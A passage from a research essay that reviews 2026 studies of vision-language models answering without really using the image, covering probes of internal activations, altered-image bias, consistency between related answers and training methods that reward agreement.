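The essay also predicts that the problem will grow, because models with more knowledge can infer more answers from the text. The nine pairings above include a small counterexample. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images on all three benchmarks, and lower without them. However, this comparison covers only two models, and Gemini 3 Pro may have scored lower without images because it refused to answer more often.

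### Why training may not prevent it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical reason why a model might learn to ignore images. During training, a model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. The difference between their average penalties is

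*L*(text only) − *L*(best) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

where the right-hand side is the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known.

A model gains less from learning to use the image when the answers are easier to predict without it. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question, so a model that reads it perfectly has a penalty of zero. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a model that ignores the image has an average penalty of 0.69. That penalty falls to 0.33 if "yes" is correct 90% of the time, and to 0.06 if "yes" is correct 99% of the time.

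The result describes the best achievable models but doesn't determine which one training will produce. The training data also never contain questions with a missing or wrong image, where the correct answer is to decline. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before fine-tuning, the model answered as if the image supported the question 44.7% of the time when the image was blank or unrelated. Training on ordinary questions with their proper images raised this rate to 96.4%. Adding blank and wrong images, with instructions to decline, lowered it to 6.1%, but the model then also declined 22.2% of questions with the right image.

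The full method lowered the rate on all ten open models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge overstates all these rates. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell to 0.4% with blank images but was still 24.4% with wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A model can detect that an image is blank without checking whether its content matches the question.

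### Looking for blind answers inside a model

Removing an image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model was not using the image it had been given. They examined the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with probes, which are small models trained to read a given property from another model's activations.

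The team first labelled the responses. A response with the image counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. It counted as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it was uncertain or couldn't answer. GPT-4o mini then reworded each question four times. When some wordings produced mirage-like responses and others did not, the team paired one response of each kind about the same image. The pairs make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic. They also show that rewording a question can change whether a model responds as if it had the image, even when the correct answer stays the same.

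The table shows accuracy after training on these pairs; guessing would give 50%. The second row for each model gives the accuracy of a classifier that was given only the words of the response.

| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, probe with image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis, words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Ovis, probe on difference | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
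| Qwen, probe with image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen, probe on difference | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probes predict better than the words alone, but their accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA is modest, and the Ovis probe for MedXpertQA was trained on only 18 responses, or nine pairs. The probe in the third row scores much higher, but some of its success comes from how the labels were made. It reads the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and the labels also come from comparing the two responses. If the responses are nearly identical, the activations recorded over their words will be similar too.

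A deeper problem with the labels is that a model may use the image and still give the same answer as it would without it, because the image shows what the text suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their labels a heuristic and their central finding correlational.

They propose that two different failures produce mirage-like answers. In the first, textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question alone. In the second, the spurious image, it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. Removing cues from a benchmark's text would address only the first.

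Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also found that the question text roughly tripled the probability Ovis gave to the correct answer on MMMU-Pro, but lowered it by about a third on VQA-RAD. The text alone therefore seems to explain little on VQA-RAD, and they infer that the model imagines an image.

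One result counts against this two-failure account. If two mechanisms were obscuring the signal on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, separating the questions that need the image from those that don't should have made the probes more accurate, but it didn't, and they scored only 58–61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that what people need an image for may differ from what a model needs it for. That is reasonable, but the account remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by altering the activations directly.

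### Familiar facts and altered images

Pictures in which a familiar fact is false test more directly whether a model relies on what it already knows. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed pieces from chessboards, and made similar changes to flags, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

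All five models answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures, but their mean accuracy was 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact.

| Task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs on animals | 2.1% |
| Elements of logos | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% |
| Pieces on chessboards | 26.3% |
| Rows and columns on game boards | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |
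| Shapes in one cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |

The figure for illusions includes the original versions. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was about 24%, and using that figure would lower the overall mean to 13%.

A model that recognised a chicken and recalled that chickens have two legs would get the same perfect score on unaltered pictures. In that sense these models used the image, but only to identify the subject. Their answers could also be consistent with each other but wrong. Shown a puma with five legs, all five models counted four and answered yes when asked whether it was an animal with four legs, so they would have passed a consistency test. Across all subjects, accuracy on such yes/no questions fell from 100% to 25.11%.

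Poor visual perception explains only part of this. A probe of the models' image encoders was 95.26% accurate on the leg-counting task, so the encoders had captured much of the information the language model needed. Removing the background, which makes the familiar subject harder to recognise, raised mean accuracy to 38.14% and more than halved the share of answers that matched the familiar fact. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Vo and colleagues saw similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

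Trusting the familiar fact may usually be sensible, since five-legged pumas exist only in edited pictures. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection with 4,500 questions about scenes that are rare but possible, using web photographs and some generated images. In one scene, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models tested answered 114.

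One study first gave a model each question without the image, to compare the answers it gave with the image to its prior assumptions. The study then counted only the questions the model had answered incorrectly without the image.

| | Correct with the image | Kept its blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |

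These scores are far better than those on the altered pictures. However, the models are also newer, the scenes are less strange and the questions offer four options, so no single cause accounts for the improvement. In most cases, the models followed the image rather than the assumption. When they were wrong, though, they had kept their blind answer 86–90% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, only a third would match the blind answer. Some excess is expected, because the blind answer is usually the most plausible wrong option, and a model that saw the scene poorly would tend to choose it too.

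## Information a model has but does not use in related answers

The models Vo and colleagues tested miscounted the legs of altered animals, although a probe could usually read the right number from their image encoders. Contradictions between answers could have a similar cause. A model may extract a fact from the image but use it for only one of two related answers, as the expression view mostly predicts. Or it may never extract the fact and so guess differently each time, as the separation view mostly predicts. To tell which is happening, a tester needs questions that all depend on the same facts, and a way to give the model those facts directly.

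### Coloured blocks

BedBench, a benchmark released in October 2026, provides both. A program joins 10 to 15 cubes into one object, colours them from a palette of 12 and draws the object from two opposite sides. It rejects an object if another shape it samples would look almost the same in both drawings. Because the program places every cube, it can compute the correct answer to any question about the object.

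One task asks for the number of blocks of each colour. Suppose an object has three red blocks, three blue, two green and one each of three other colours, so there are six colours, and red and blue are the most common. A model that reports these counts and then names green as the most common colour has given inconsistent answers.

An answer to the counting task is correct only if all 12 counts are right, including the zeros. The best of 16 models, the open model Gemma4-31B, answered correctly for 7.2% of objects. The best commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 6.0%. Thirty volunteers each answered one such question, and 28 of them (93.3%) got it right.

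The models scored low mainly because they miscounted individual colours, not because the scoring was strict. The 12 open models, answering without written reasoning, got all the counts right for 0.68% of objects, about ten times what independent errors would produce at their accuracy on single colours. They counted only 32.5% of the colours present correctly, whereas always answering with the rounded average count for each colour would have got 61.5% right. Asking about one colour at a time raised the models' accuracy only to 33.2%.

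The three-dimensional drawings account for much of the difficulty. When the team showed Qwen3.5-27B the same blocks as separate flat tiles, its score on complete counts rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Most of its remaining errors came from calling one gold block yellow, and treating gold and yellow as the same colour raised the score to 89.8%. With the original drawings, the model reported an average of 14.9 blocks per object, while the true average was 11.4. It may have counted blocks twice if they were visible from both sides, but the team did not test this.

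### Training a model to count

The team next trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 new objects with their correct colour counts, changing only the language model and not the image encoder or the connecting layer. They then tested the model on the benchmark's 100 objects, without written reasoning.

| Question | Information given | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count every colour, before training | Images | 3.0% |
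| Count every colour, after training | Images | 68.6% |
| Name the most common colours, before training | Images | 18.0% |
| Name the most common colours, after training | Images | 35.0% |
| Name the most common colours, after training | The model's own counts, as text | 74.2% |
| Name the most common colours, after training | The correct counts, as text | 99.0% |

After training, the model could usually count the colours, but it still named the most common ones correctly for only about a third of objects. When the team removed the images and gave the model its own earlier counts as text, its accuracy more than doubled. It didn't do even better because some of those counts were wrong. For objects whose colours it had counted exactly right, it named the most common ones correctly 99.4% of the time from the text and 40.8% from the images.

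The number of contradictions is unsurprising given the model's accuracy on each question. The most common colours implied by its counts were right for 74.6% of objects, and its direct answers were right for 35.0%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be right for about 26% of objects, and two wrong answers would seldom match. The direct answer actually agreed with the counts for 36.8% of objects. These accuracies do not explain why the model did so much worse on the direct question, which its own counts could answer.

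Part of the reason may be that the question is harder than it sounds. The objects have more than seven colours on average, so several colours often tie for first place, and a correct answer must name all of them. People also did worse on this question than on the full counts (76.7% compared with 93.3%), although a gap of five people out of 30 could be chance. But ties can't explain the model's errors when it had the counts as text, because it handled almost all ties correctly.

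More likely, the model failed because it had to count and compare within one immediate answer. It succeeded once it had the counts as text, so the experiment comes close to meeting Firestone's standard for attributing a failure to performance, which supports the expression view. Training may also have tied counting to one form of question, so that the model didn't count at all when asked about the most common colours. If so, a defender of the separation view could fairly say that the model has learned to respond to a prompt without acquiring a general grasp of the object.

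### Agreement with a model's own counts

Other models show the same inconsistency. Across the 12 open models, the direct answer about the most common colours matched the model's own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. For four commercial models (GPT-5, Grok-4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), the figure was 39.0%. The direct answer about the number of different colours matched the counts more often, for 32.1% of objects with the open models and 65.8% with the commercial ones. Chance would give about 17%.

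These figures are weaker evidence of unused knowledge than the training experiment. Only 41 of the open models' 6,000 sets of counts were completely correct, so a conflicting answer to a second question may just be another misreading. In those 41 cases, the direct answer about the most common colours agreed with the counts 61% of the time. The remaining 39% is a substantial failure rate, but it is based on very few examples.

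The models' answers for the total number of blocks matched the sum of their own colour counts for only 4.0% of objects, slightly less than the 5.4% expected by chance. The direct totals were right for 31.8% of objects and the sums for 3.8%, so the models evidently did not find the total by adding up the colours. They estimated it separately, and did slightly worse than always giving the most frequent total, which would score 34%. Two unconnected estimates of the same object will often contradict each other even if the image encoder's output contains all the facts.

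### Thinking, size and missing images

Letting the open models reason in writing, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, raised their average score on the number of colours from 27.1% to 41.0%, and raised agreement between that answer and their own counts from 32.1% to 55.1%. Agreement on the most common colours hardly changed, and complete counts only rose from 0.7% to 1.0%. A model can easily list colours in writing, but the list doesn't help if the model has misread the object. The team annotated 44 written reasoning traces that led to wrong answers and found visual misreadings in 42.

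More reasoning made some answers worse. For the two largest open models, accuracy in counting the total number of blocks fell from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8% with reasoning and a limit of 4,096 tokens. In many traces, the model was repeating earlier steps when it reached the token limit.

Accuracy improved unevenly with model size. From the smallest standard Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), it rose by 18 to 42 points on six of the 13 tasks. One of the six was naming the most common colours, where accuracy rose from zero to 18%, but accuracy on complete colour counts stayed close to zero. A larger model can therefore give better answers to one question about an object while still being unable to answer another that the first depends on.

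The team also removed the images from three open models. Accuracy fell to zero on complete colour counts and to 2% or less on questions about the most common colours, so blind answering can't explain the results on those tasks. Blind answering worked better on other tasks. For example, all three models answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors and scored 43% because that was often correct.

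A multiple-choice version of the block-counting task showed that a high score can be misleading. As a deliberate control, the team listed five totals in order of size and always put the correct one third. Gemma4-31B scored 78% with the images. Without them, it scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

### What a probe can establish

To test whether Qwen3.5-27B lost the colour counts before they reached its language model, the team trained a probe on the image vectors that the language model receives. The probe was a small network that learned which vectors to attend to and produced 12 counts. It got every count right for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for the untrained VLM. The connecting layer had therefore not destroyed the necessary information.

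The gap between the probe's 65.0% and the VLM's 3.0% exaggerates how badly the VLM uses that information, because the probe had trained on 800 objects with correct answers and the VLM had not. The fair comparison is with the VLM after training on the same objects, which scored 68.6%, slightly higher than the probe.

A powerful probe can also work out part of the answer itself. People can work out the counts from the two drawings, so the pixels contain that information too, even though no counting has been done. The more of the counting the probe does, the less its success shows about what the model has already worked out. A simpler linear probe, which received only the average of the vectors for each view, got 21.0% of objects right. The stronger probe got 28.0% right with 200 training objects and 65.0% with 800, and its accuracy was still rising.

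A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret. The team's first linear probes, trained on the 100 benchmark objects, recovered complete counts for at most 3.5% of them. Better probes and more training data later showed that the encoders did contain the information these first results suggested they lacked.

*CueClash* (2026) applied a simpler probe, a linear regression, to the hidden states of two Qwen3-VL models. The probe recovered far more of a scene's three-dimensional layout than the models included in the maps they drew. Less of this result comes from the probe's own computation, but a linear probe still learns from correct examples and may pick out a pattern that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

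Stronger evidence comes from changing part of a model after the image encoder and seeing whether its answers change. The two largest Gemma 4 models in BedBench happen to provide this kind of test. Probes of their image encoders gave almost identical results, but one model named the right number of colours for 27.4% of objects and the other for 52.8%. The difference must come mostly from how the rest of each model uses similar visual information.

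### When the image and caption disagree

Models can also encode information about a contradiction without using it in their answers. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave four VLMs images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog labelled "A photo of a cat". They then asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. For almost every combination of model and dataset, accuracy was lower than when the model was given only the image or only the caption. Most wrong answers came from the source the question had not asked about.

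On one set of everyday photographs, probes could recover both the object in the image and the object in the caption from the models' internal representations. Another probe could detect whether the two matched, with nearly perfect accuracy in the final layers. This was usually easy because the false labels were random and could pair a horse with a car. Hua and colleagues caution that the probe's success doesn't imply that the model uses the information appropriately.

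They therefore altered the models' internal processing. In Qwen2.5-VL, they multiplied the output of one attention head by ten. The model then got better at reporting whichever source the question asked about, and this held for every dataset except one about the colours of birds. They did not retrain the model, so it must already have had the relevant information. For this task, the result supports the expression view much better than the probes alone do.

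Here the model received the image and the caption together, so the result doesn't show that a VLM can detect contradictions between answers it gives in separate sessions.

### Facts that are hard to combine

Some failures to use known facts have little to do with vision. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave VLMs grids of cards with prices, weights, colours and a list of compatible items. The models had to choose a set of items that stayed within the budgets and met all other conditions. With eight cards, Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time.

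The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every factual question about the grid correctly in 362 of 400 cases, so reading the full grid was not the main obstacle. It chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those 362 cases. Choosing three of the eight items at random would succeed 1.8% of the time, since only one of the 56 possible sets is correct.

Giving the facts as text helped much less than it did in BedBench, raising Gemma-3-27B's score to only 33.5%. Finding the largest of 12 written numbers is trivial, but finding a set of items that satisfies several conditions is a difficult search even when the facts are written down. If a model reads the prices correctly and still picks three items that together exceed the budget, its choice conflicts with the prices it read, but the cause may be ordinary difficulty with reasoning.

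Dai and colleagues also found that a probe could read information about which cards belonged to the solution before the model began its answer. Replacing the model's internal states with those from a clean run corrected some wrong decisions. They warn that the layer where this replacement works isn't necessarily where the error began.

### From blocks to photographs

BedBench's results are hard to extend to ordinary images. Its objects are unfamiliar, neighbouring blocks have deliberately similar brightness, and few everyday questions require 12 exact counts. Its central experiment also covers only one model trained on one task. The results show that a VLM can give an answer about an image and fail to draw an immediate consequence of that answer, but not how often this happens with photographs.

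Some evidence suggests that unused visual information is a wider problem. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, examined three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. The evidence needed for the correct answer could be read from the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. This delay is not necessarily a fault, since the answer has to form at some layer. More worryingly, a substantial fraction of answers stayed the same and still received credit as the images were increasingly blurred. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that in six models the image encoder registered changes that many answers did not reflect, though an unchanged answer is a mistake only if the change mattered to the question.

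The most direct test on photographs is CRISP, a benchmark introduced in *From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026). It has 9,839 questions about 1,162 scenes, half indoors and half on streets. Each object has a number, so a question can be as simple as "Is object 1 in front of object 4?" Other questions require a distance in metres, a ranking by height, or the view from another object's position.

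In a separate task, the model describes the same scene in a fixed format called a scene graph. It receives a list of the objects, with one chosen as the centre. It must give each object's width, length, height and distance from the camera. It must also give the distance from the central object to each of the others, and the direction in words such as "left" and "behind".

A program then derives an answer to each question from the model's description alone, and Li and Yu compare it with the model's direct answer. The consistency score measures how well the two answers agree, whether or not they are right. Numerical answers get partial credit based on how close the two numbers are.

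| | Direct answers | Answers derived from the model's description | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4 | 59.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.3 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.9 | 42.0 | 39.0 |

Answers based on GPT-5.2's description of a scene scored ten points higher than its direct answers, and the gap for Gemini 3 Flash was six points. Both models answered with their thinking mode switched off, so they had little opportunity to work through the geometry first. The two smaller open models showed the opposite pattern, as their direct answers were better than their descriptions could support. Li and Yu attribute such answers to shortcuts, but a description can also be too imprecise to settle a question that the model answers properly from the image.

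Independent errors would produce consistency scores similar to these. At GPT-5.2's two accuracies, independent errors would give about 50% agreement if every question were yes/no, and about 36% if every question had four options and wrong answers were spread evenly. CRISP mixes these formats with numerical questions, so GPT-5.2's consistency score of 48.9 isn't evidence of contradictions beyond its ordinary errors. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 55.2 is higher than both estimates.

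### Missing facts and unused facts

Li and Yu also asked the questions again with a scene description added to the image, using the model's own description in one version and a correct one in the other. This helps separate the effect of not using reported facts from the effect of getting them wrong.

| | Image only | With its own description | With the correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.8 | 54.8 | 77.7 |
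| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4 | 58.3 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.2 | 52.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.3 | 54.0 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.9 | 44.2 | 65.5 |

Li and Yu's detailed results show that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained at least as much from their own descriptions as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they call the only model that benefited. GPT-5.2 gained only six points from its own description but 29 from the correct one, so most of its shortfall came from wrong facts, not from a failure to use the facts it had reported.

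How much a model gains from its own description depends on the question. On ranking objects, GPT-5.2 scored 30.0% from the image, 55.2% with its own description and 80.8% with the correct one, so about half of the gain from a correct description came from facts it could already report. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share was about a third. On distances in metres, GPT-5.2 scored 51.8 from the image and only 42.9 with its own description, because writing down a poor estimate doesn't improve it. The correct description, which often contained the answer, raised this score to 100.

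The expression view therefore explains more of the errors on questions that combine several facts, like BedBench's question about the most common colours. The separation view better fits errors on single measurements, where the reported fact is more often wrong. But a wrong report doesn't prove that the information was missing, as CueClash's poorly drawn maps show. Li and Yu treat the "disconnect" between perception and reasoning as a pattern in behaviour, not a proven mechanism.

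## Whether scale, longer reasoning and training for consistency help

Some contradictions occur because a model misreads a fact, and others because it reports a fact but doesn't use it. The convergence view predicts that scale, longer reasoning and further training will all make VLMs more consistent, because better models should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The closest test of this prediction at very high accuracy uses only text.

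### One question in five wordings

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five logic questions. One base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Four rewordings follow:

- The contrapositive version replaces the rule with an equivalent one: if the ground is not wet, it is not raining.
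- The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- The negated version asks whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer changes to "no".
- The passive version asks whether the ground "is made wet", as a check on harmless rewording.

Some families replace one or two of these with other rewrites, such as a change to "all" or "some". The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen call the share of families with five correct answers "family consistency", but it measures joint accuracy. They define the two middle columns as the share of families in which a model got both the base question and the reworded one right. That share can't exceed base accuracy, yet GPT-5.4's 95.4% for double negation with high reasoning does. The columns therefore probably show how often the two answers agreed, right or wrong.

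| | Base question | With contrapositive | With double negation | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 both answer 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4-mini gets at least one of the five versions wrong in about 40% of the question families, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4. With 98.9% accuracy on one wording, a model could get every version right in anywhere from none to 98.9% of the families. If GPT-5.4-mini had been 98.9% accurate on each of the five versions, it would have made 20 errors in total, and at least 94.3% of the families would have been fully correct.

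Judging by the published scores, GPT-5.4-mini answered about 90% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If its errors were independent, its joint accuracy would be roughly 60%, so most of the fall to 60.3% comes from lower accuracy on the reworded questions and from requiring five correct answers at once. Still, the model contradicted itself in 38.6% of families, answering the base question correctly but getting at least one logically linked question wrong.

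High reasoning effort removed many of these errors for GPT-5.4-mini, but telling the model to think step by step raised its joint accuracy by only 1.4 points. For GPT-5.4, overall joint accuracy did not change with high reasoning effort, because a large gain on some families offset a large loss on others. Joint accuracy fell from 92% to 20% on the 50 families about "all" and "some". On the other 300 families, it rose from 85.7% to 97.7%, which reduced the number of failed families from 43 to 7.

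That collapse may be due as much to the questions as to the model. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in these families, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen describe them as a refusal to accept valid inferences between "all" and "some". But whether some of these inferences are valid depends on the logic used. In everyday speech, "all the books are old" implies that some books are old, but in modern formal logic it does not, because the statement is true even if there are no books. If the questions rely on steps like this, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer. Gu and Chen checked the labels themselves and did not measure agreement between annotators.

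A faulty key would not fully explain the model's inconsistency, though. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 of the 50 double negations but only 24 of the base questions, so it answered two equivalent questions differently in at least 14 families. Dropping a category after seeing the results also makes the reasoning version look better, so 97.7% is best read as its score on the other six categories.

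The same arithmetic applies to images, and *NegVQA* found a similar difficulty with negation in VLMs. But the error rates can't be applied to VLMs, because these questions come from templates and the text supplies every premise, so a model can't misread a scene. A model that reasons at length about text also has the premises in words, whereas a VLM has to refer back to the image.

### Looking again

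Reasoning VLMs often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs actually re-examine the image after writing this. They took 800 questions from four benchmarks, including 200 from MMMU-Pro. For each question, annotators used an image generator to make a similar picture with a different correct answer.

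A model first reasoned about one picture. The team then added a sentence about checking the image again, swapped in the other picture and let the model continue from its own text. A model that really checked the image again should have given the answer for the new picture. Each model had an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions and a "thinking" version trained to write long reasoning. The table shows accuracy without the swap and after it.

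| | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% |

The thinking versions were more accurate in normal use but lost more accuracy after the swap. Shi and colleagues report that their losses were nearly three times as large, but this is true only of the larger Qwen3-VL models. For the other models in the table, the losses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as large. Size didn't help either, as the largest Qwen3-VL thinking model lost 55 points and the smallest lost 39. When each model was tested on the two sets of pictures separately, its accuracy differed by at most 6.3 points, so the second pictures were not much harder.

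After the picture was swapped, the largest thinking model scored 85.4% when a user asked it in a new turn to look again, with its earlier reasoning still in place. This was close to its normal 88.8%. Doubling the attention Qwen3-VL-8B's thinking version gave to the image raised its score after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%, without retraining. This is good evidence for the expression view, because the information was available and removing a specific obstacle restored much of the accuracy.

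The experiment matters for cases in which the model's first reading of the picture was wrong, even though nobody swaps the picture in ordinary use. If a VLM wrongly writes early on that the cup is to the left of the plate, it may later say it will check and just repeat the mistake, and a second session that starts with a different reading will contradict the first. This fits the finding in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which introduced BedBench, that written reasoning helped models combine colours they had listed but hardly improved their full colour counts.

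Asking a model to reconsider its answer carries its own risk. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for compact models, includes examples in which Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed their answers when a tester asked them to reconsider. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so before the tester had suggested any false answer. The small open model Gemma-4-E4B passed the same check on another image by keeping a wrong answer.

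Shi and colleagues tested only open models, because commercial services don't let testers change the image partway through an answer. The nearest evidence for a recent commercial model comes from *CueClash*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged three-dimensional relations in images. It scored 85.7% when it answered directly and 86.5% with written reasoning. Stating the thresholds for the relations in the prompt raised its score to 93.2%, a much larger gain than written reasoning produced on this task.

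### Rewarding agreement

Another approach is to train a model directly for consistency. Jing and colleagues trained ConVLM, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, this way. For the training data, they used GPT-4.1 to generate two related questions, with answers, about each of 5,000 photographs. No person checked the answers.

ConVLM then went through reinforcement learning. It generated eight answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. An answer received 1 point if it matched GPT-4.1's answer. It also received 0.5 points if it agreed with the model's answer to the partner question. Two answers counted as agreeing if both matched GPT-4.1's or neither did, so a wrong answer received 0.5 points when the partner answer was also wrong and nothing when it was correct.

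The agreement reward is less sensitive to wrong labels than the accuracy reward. Suppose the correct answers are "yes, the batter has hit the ball" and "the ball is moving away", but GPT-4.1 got both wrong. The accuracy reward then rewards the model for giving two false answers. The agreement reward still works as intended, because a model that gives both correct answers matches neither of GPT-4.1's and so counts as consistent. Jing and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was often wrong on both questions in a pair. If it is wrong on only one, however, the agreement reward rewards contradictory answers.

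The table uses ConVBench, the team's own paired benchmark, and adds the consistency that independent errors would produce at each model's accuracy.

| | Single-question accuracy | Joint accuracy | Consistency | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.1% | 32.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| ConVLM-7B | 80.2% | 66.8% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.3% | 33.2% | 41.9% | 53.0% |
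| ConVLM-3B | 79.8% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| ConVLM-3B, agreement reward only | 78.2% | 61.7% | 67.1% | 65.9% |

The 7B model's consistency rose by 20 points, and its higher accuracy alone would account for about 17 of them. The smaller model started well below its baseline and ended slightly above it, so its training also removed contradictions that ordinary errors didn't explain.

The agreement reward alone raised the 3B model's accuracy almost as much as the full method did. This may be because the reward reinforces the answers the model already tends to give. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one yes/no question about a photograph and 60% of the time on its partner. A correct answer to the second question agrees with the model's answer to the first 80% of the time, and a wrong one only 20% of the time. A correct answer to the first question agrees with its answer to the second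 60% of the time, and a wrong one 40% of the time. Training therefore favours the correct answer to both. If the model is right only 30% of the time on one question and 40% on the other, training makes both wrong answers more likely. Rewarding agreement should therefore improve accuracy on photographs that a model usually reads correctly and reduce it on those it usually misreads.

It is unclear how much of ConVLM's success comes from the agreement reward. The version labelled as lacking this reward still used it, at a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so no run used the accuracy reward alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers, with no reward for agreement, reached 72.6% consistency and 67.0% joint accuracy on ConVBench, better than ConVLM-3B. Jing and colleagues had VLMs write both the training and benchmark questions from similar prompts, so a model could improve its score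 just by learning that style of question.

The method did better on other images. On V\*Bench, a test of visual search, it raised the 3B model's accuracy from 64.4% to 80.2%. The agreement reward alone raised accuracy to 75.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.7%. The improvement therefore extends beyond the benchmark's own style, although how much of it comes from the agreement reward is uncertain.

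### Agreement on wrong answers

*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm directly. Its method, SAGE, starts with a question whose answer is known and changes the image or the wording so that the answer changes predictably. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, flipping the photograph horizontally must change the answer from "left" to "right". Reordering the options must change the letter of the correct answer but not the option it stands for.

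The model being trained also proposes new changes as short programs, each with a rule for converting the answer and a rule for which questions it applies to. The second rule excludes questions that the change would spoil, such as those that require reading text in a mirrored image. A checking program rejects a proposal if it doesn't run, gives different results on different runs, duplicates an earlier one or has the wrong answer rule, such as a horizontal flip that leaves "left" as "left". A proposal that passes must also apply to at least 32 trial pairs, and the model must get exactly one of the two answers right on at least 10% of them.

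Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't guarantee that a pair is valid, particularly for changes to colour, viewpoint or negation. After training, about 88% of the model's proposals had a correct answer rule, up from 53% at the start.

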